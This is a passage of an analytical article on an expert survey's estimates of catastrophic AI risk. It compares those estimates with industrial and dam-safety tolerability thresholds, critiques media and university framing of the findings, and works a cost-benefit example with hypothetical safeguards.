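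HSE normally weighs benefits in this way only for risks below its unacceptable line. For industrial accidents, it based that line on the risk from plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after Parliament discussed it. Nobody has made a comparable decision for AI. According to Jackson and colleagues, most AI risk thresholds are still qualitative, such as "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. They describe California's law as covering risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but this definition sets no maximum probability.

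Saeri and colleagues call 10% a "descriptive reference level" for comparing the 24 risks, "not an objective threshold". For mass deaths, the exact level hardly matters, because the dam-safety limits are so much lower. But the estimates for all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more with mitigations, so if every catastrophe meant mass deaths, all the risks would be intolerable, including toxic content and unequal performance. The dam-safety limits therefore can't be used to decide which risk to tackle first. That every estimate is so far above the limits also suggests that many panel members had a milder kind of catastrophe in mind than a dam engineer would assume.

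### The case for caution

Defenders of the researchers' conclusion can reply that uncertainty is a reason to act. HSE applies the precautionary principle when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur but the evidence is too uncertain to assess the risk with confidence. A plausible account of how the harm would happen is enough, even if the chance is remote. Regulators then plan for credible bad scenarios and demand stricter measures as the uncertainty grows. The principle would probably cover AI-assisted biological weapons. But this argument does not depend on the panel's estimates, and would be equally strong if the experts had put the probability at 1%.

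Engineers at the Bureau of Reclamation concentrate on reducing a risk if they are confident that it is high, but if they have little confidence in the estimate, they first try to understand the risk better. For AI, this approach would favour more testing and incident reporting before expensive restrictions.

A second reply is that the estimates could be far too high and still exceed the limits. If the panel overestimated tenfold, a 10% chance of a million deaths would become 1%, which is still about 2,000 times the limit for a single dam and more than five times the combined figure for 360 dams. The risk would also be 1% if the panel was right but only a tenth of its estimate was for mass deaths. If both were true, the risk would be 0.1%, below the combined figure. But even the forecasting panel's experts, whose estimates were much lower, gave a 0.3% chance that AI would cause the deaths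 of a tenth of humanity by 2030.

### Whom the panel held responsible

Delphi members also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible those groups were for addressing it. Developers of general-purpose AI had a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored equally high for most risks.

AI users and other affected people scored highest for vulnerability, with medians of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Affected people who were not users scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks. Developers typically scored 3 or 4 for vulnerability, since they could face lawsuits, reputational damage and new regulation, but not the direct harm. Companies that supply computing power and data scored lowest for vulnerability. One member compared AI to social media, where individuals share false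 stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

Information, national security and finance were the most vulnerable of the 14 economic sectors. Health care was highly vulnerable to discrimination, loss of privacy and overreliance on AI.

Members agreed most about the extremes, reaching a consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The responsibility ratings are harder to interpret because they combined who ought to act, who is able to act, and who contributes to the harm. A high score for governments could reflect any of these.

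Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers will not be enough. This is their own inference, because they did not ask the panel to rate it. They argue that cautious developers can fall behind competitors, and some panel members' comments support their view. The panel's probabilities can't confirm the conclusion, because the mitigation scenario assumed efforts by both companies and governments, not by companies alone.

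MIT's website blurs this distinction by listing the need for rules and enforcement among the implications that "experts point to". Slattery was more careful in MIT Sloan's announcement, saying that laws and treaties "may become necessary".

The inference may still be right. Saeri and colleagues add that competition gives companies a reason to push for weaker regulation, so the two groups with the most responsibility could fail together. Dam safety is an imperfect model. The Bureau of Reclamation owns the dams it assesses, so its guidelines resemble a developer's own safety policy more than outside regulation. But the bureau is a public agency with no competitors, and it runs its dam-safety programme under a law that Congress passed in 1978, two years after the bureau's Teton Dam failed.

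### How "catastrophic" became "could kill millions"

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, published in July 2026, opens with a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI will either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". The full definition, with the $100 billion alternative, comes several paragraphs later. Anyone who read only the opening would think that experts saw a 20% chance of millions of deaths. The panel gave no probability for deaths alone, and its 21.5% was the chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe, not the chance that AI would gain them.

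Axios also reports that the chances stayed above 10% with mitigations, but it omits that this was true of only five of the 24 risks. Two of the five risks Axios lists, competitive dynamics and false information, fell to 7%.

The universities' wording also became stronger. The paper's discussion says the risk would be intolerable under "many" frameworks, its conclusion says "most", and MIT's website says "most established". A heading in MIT Sloan's announcement puts the risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds". An accurate summary would be that experts, on average, saw about a one-in-five chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards.

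### What choosing a safeguard would require

Calling a risk intolerable does not show how to reduce it. Under the withdrawn guidance, companies had to reduce an intolerable risk "almost irrespective of cost", and HSE would rule out an activity that nobody could make safe enough. Applied literally, that guidance could justify halting AI development, because the panel still put every risk at 5% or more with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues instead suggest regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency rules. A government choosing among these would need to know the cost, effect and side effects of each, which the survey did not cover.

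For tolerable risks, HSE expects companies to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance mentions a suggested maximum cost of ten times the benefit, with lower multiples for smaller risks.

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing a million people over five years, or 10,000 deaths on average, and a government values preventing each death at $2 million. It is considering two invented safeguards:

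| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $8 billion | $60 billion |
| Remaining risk | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Average deaths prevented | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Value of the deaths prevented | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| Cost as a multiple of that value | 2 | 6 |

Both safeguards are worth adopting if the government will pay up to ten times the benefit, but if it will pay at most three times the benefit, only A is worth adopting. Side effects could change these results. HSE gives the example of a ban on one solvent that leads factories to use a more dangerous one. If safeguard B delayed new medicines and so caused 3,000 deaths, it would save only 2,000 lives on balance, and its cost would be 15 times its benefit.

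Whether a safeguard is worth its cost also depends on the size of the original risk. If the risk were really 0.1% and safeguard A still removed a fifth of it, A would prevent 200 deaths on average and cost 20 times its benefit. An error in the risk estimate could therefore change whether a safeguard is worth its cost, even if the error is too small to make the risk tolerable. For AI, even the effects of safeguards are unknown, because current methods can't measure them, according to Jackson and colleagues.

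Governments do not need to wait for all these numbers before acting. While the Bureau of Reclamation studies a dangerous dam, it can take temporary steps, such as updating the emergency plan, monitoring the dam more closely and stockpiling repair materials. It does not require that these steps measurably reduce the risk. Restricting the water level is among the most expensive options, and senior officials must approve it. For AI, the nearest equivalents to the cheaper steps are incident reporting and outside testing, and the nearest equivalent to restricting the water level is a pause in development.
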